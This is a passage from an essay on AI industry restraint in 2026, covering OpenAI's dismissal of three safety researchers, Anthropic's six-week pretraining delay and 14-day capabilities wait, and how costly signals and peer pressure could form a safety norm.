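Some measures might require less trust. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a record of how the perplexity of its models had improved, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using it to set a pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Rivals could compare the figures without revealing how they achieved them. But the figures describe only pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and a company can make a model much more capable afterwards. Someone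 would also have to check that companies reported their figures honestly.

### A dispute about loyalty

On October 9 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

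The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company needs to keep some secrets, and employees who agree to keep them have a duty to the company. But safety researchers also have a duty to the public if the public is in danger. Evaluators depend on researchers honoring that duty to the public, because they rarely know what to ask until an employee tells them. If employees think a frank answer could get them fired, evaluators may learn little even with access to the company's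 offices and computers. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules about what its staff may tell evaluators.

### Six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what people intend). He said no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

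A costly step is better evidence of sincerity than a statement because insincere companies are less likely to take it. Suppose half of all companies are sincere, meaning they would give up profit for safety. If all of the sincere companies and 90 percent of the others would call for a slowdown, then a call raises the chance that a company is sincere only from 50 to 53 percent. If 60 percent of sincere companies but only 20 percent of the others would delay a training run, then a delay raises that chance from 50 to 75 percent.

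It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, and that it kept releasing products. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month on October 26, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they don't seem to have thought it very expensive.

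The delay also did little to slow the race. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Keeping up the 14-day wait would do more. In the same model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

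METR's finding gives a sense of how large these numbers are. A company that doubles its speed and then stops completely for six weeks still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks.

### What a norm would look like

Few of the year's events have a single cause, but the table gives the most likely main one:

| Step in 2026 | What mainly supported it | Cost to those who took it |
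|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to slow if all rivals did | Prudence | None until every rival agreed |
| Employees' statement | An emerging norm, and loyalty to a profession | Small |
| Coxon's resignation | Fear of the technology | A job |
| OpenAI's training halts | Fear of another incident | Lost time, of unknown value |
| White House Accord | A pledge that may become a contract or law | Small so far |
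| Outside evaluators | A norm that Anthropic hoped to set by example | Some secrecy |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Prudence and conscience, hard to separate | Probably small |

The spread of evaluators from Anthropic to OpenAI is the best sign so far that one company's restraint can influence another. This influence might work through hiring. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. This mild social penalty relies on self-interest, because companies compete for talent. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits, and thezvi suspects that some candidates praise its practices because they want the job.

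Restraint by a company that is behind would be stronger evidence than restraint by the leader, because slowing down would reduce its chance of catching up. So far competitors have kept releasing models. Google and OpenAI both released one in November, although Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, had reported in August that OpenAI was slowing its releases. A release doesn't prove that a company is racing, since it may have finished the training months earlier. Better evidence of restraint would be if Meta or SpaceXAI, for example, postponed a training run that could have closed the gap, and let outsiders confirm the delay.

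Peers would also have to punish a breach. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei urged every company to act as if it had happened to them. This was a sensible way to encourage safety work, but it spared OpenAI the disapproval that enforces a norm. The 14-day wait offers a clearer test, because Anthropic has said exactly what it will not do. If evaluators found that Anthropic had used a new model for capabilities research on the third day, its researchers could leave for a competitor, and other companies could refuse to share security information with it until it stopped.
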